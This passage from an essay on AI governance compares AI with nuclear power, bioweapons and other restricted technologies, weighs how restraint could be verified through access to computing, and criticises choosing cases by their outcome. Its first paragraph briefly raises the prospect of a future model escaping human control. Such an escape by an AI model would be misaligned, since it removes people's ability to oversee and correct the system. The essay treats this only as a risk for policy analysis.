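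As with nuclear power, smaller accidents can reveal some of AI's dangers. The United States adopted stricter policy after the hacking incidents of 2026, even though China was catching up. But an accident tends to make people cautious mainly about accidents of the same kind. Voters learned about reactor fires from Chernobyl, whereas a hacking incident reveals less about whether a future model might escape human control.

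Checking whether states are showing restraint is probably easier for AI than it was for biological weapons, because training the largest models still requires a lot of computing power. It is harder than for nuclear power, because a company can train or use a model inside an ordinary data center without outsiders knowing what the model can do. Inspectors would need access to the computers because satellite photographs of the buildings would not be enough.

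Visible harm and easy verification don't fully explain which technologies states restricted. Europe restricted genetically modified crops without clear evidence that they harmed health, and countries restricted embryo editing although they couldn't inspect every clinic. Both technologies offered states little strategic advantage, and that may matter more than visible harm or easy verification. Six technologies are too few to test this, especially since public values, industry lobbying and the available substitutes also differed.

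### Cases chosen by their outcome

These technologies are a biased sample because they are famous partly for what happened to them. Suppose that states race to develop 40 technologies and develop another 40 without a rival, and that four in each group cause a serious accident. Someone who looks only for accidents during races will find four cases that seem to show that rivalry causes accidents, even though the accident rate was the same without it.

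With the polio vaccine, haste caused harm even though there was no foreign rival. In 1955 American officials licensed it within a day under political pressure, and some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues report 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths. The case shows that public demand for a valuable product, like rivalry, can lead a government to cut corners.

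Lists of technologies that states have held back include those still restricted but omit those that states resisted for a while and then accepted. In vitro fertilization met strong opposition in the 1970s and is now routine, and nuclear power could drop off the list too if Europe's return to it continues. A fairer study would choose its technologies before looking at the outcomes. For example, it could take every major weapon that both superpowers considered between 1945 and 1990 and examine how the precautions each side took varied with the closeness of the race.

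Even that study couldn't include a disaster that killed everyone. If the Trinity nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, no historian would have been left to record it. Human survival is therefore weak evidence that such gambles were safe.
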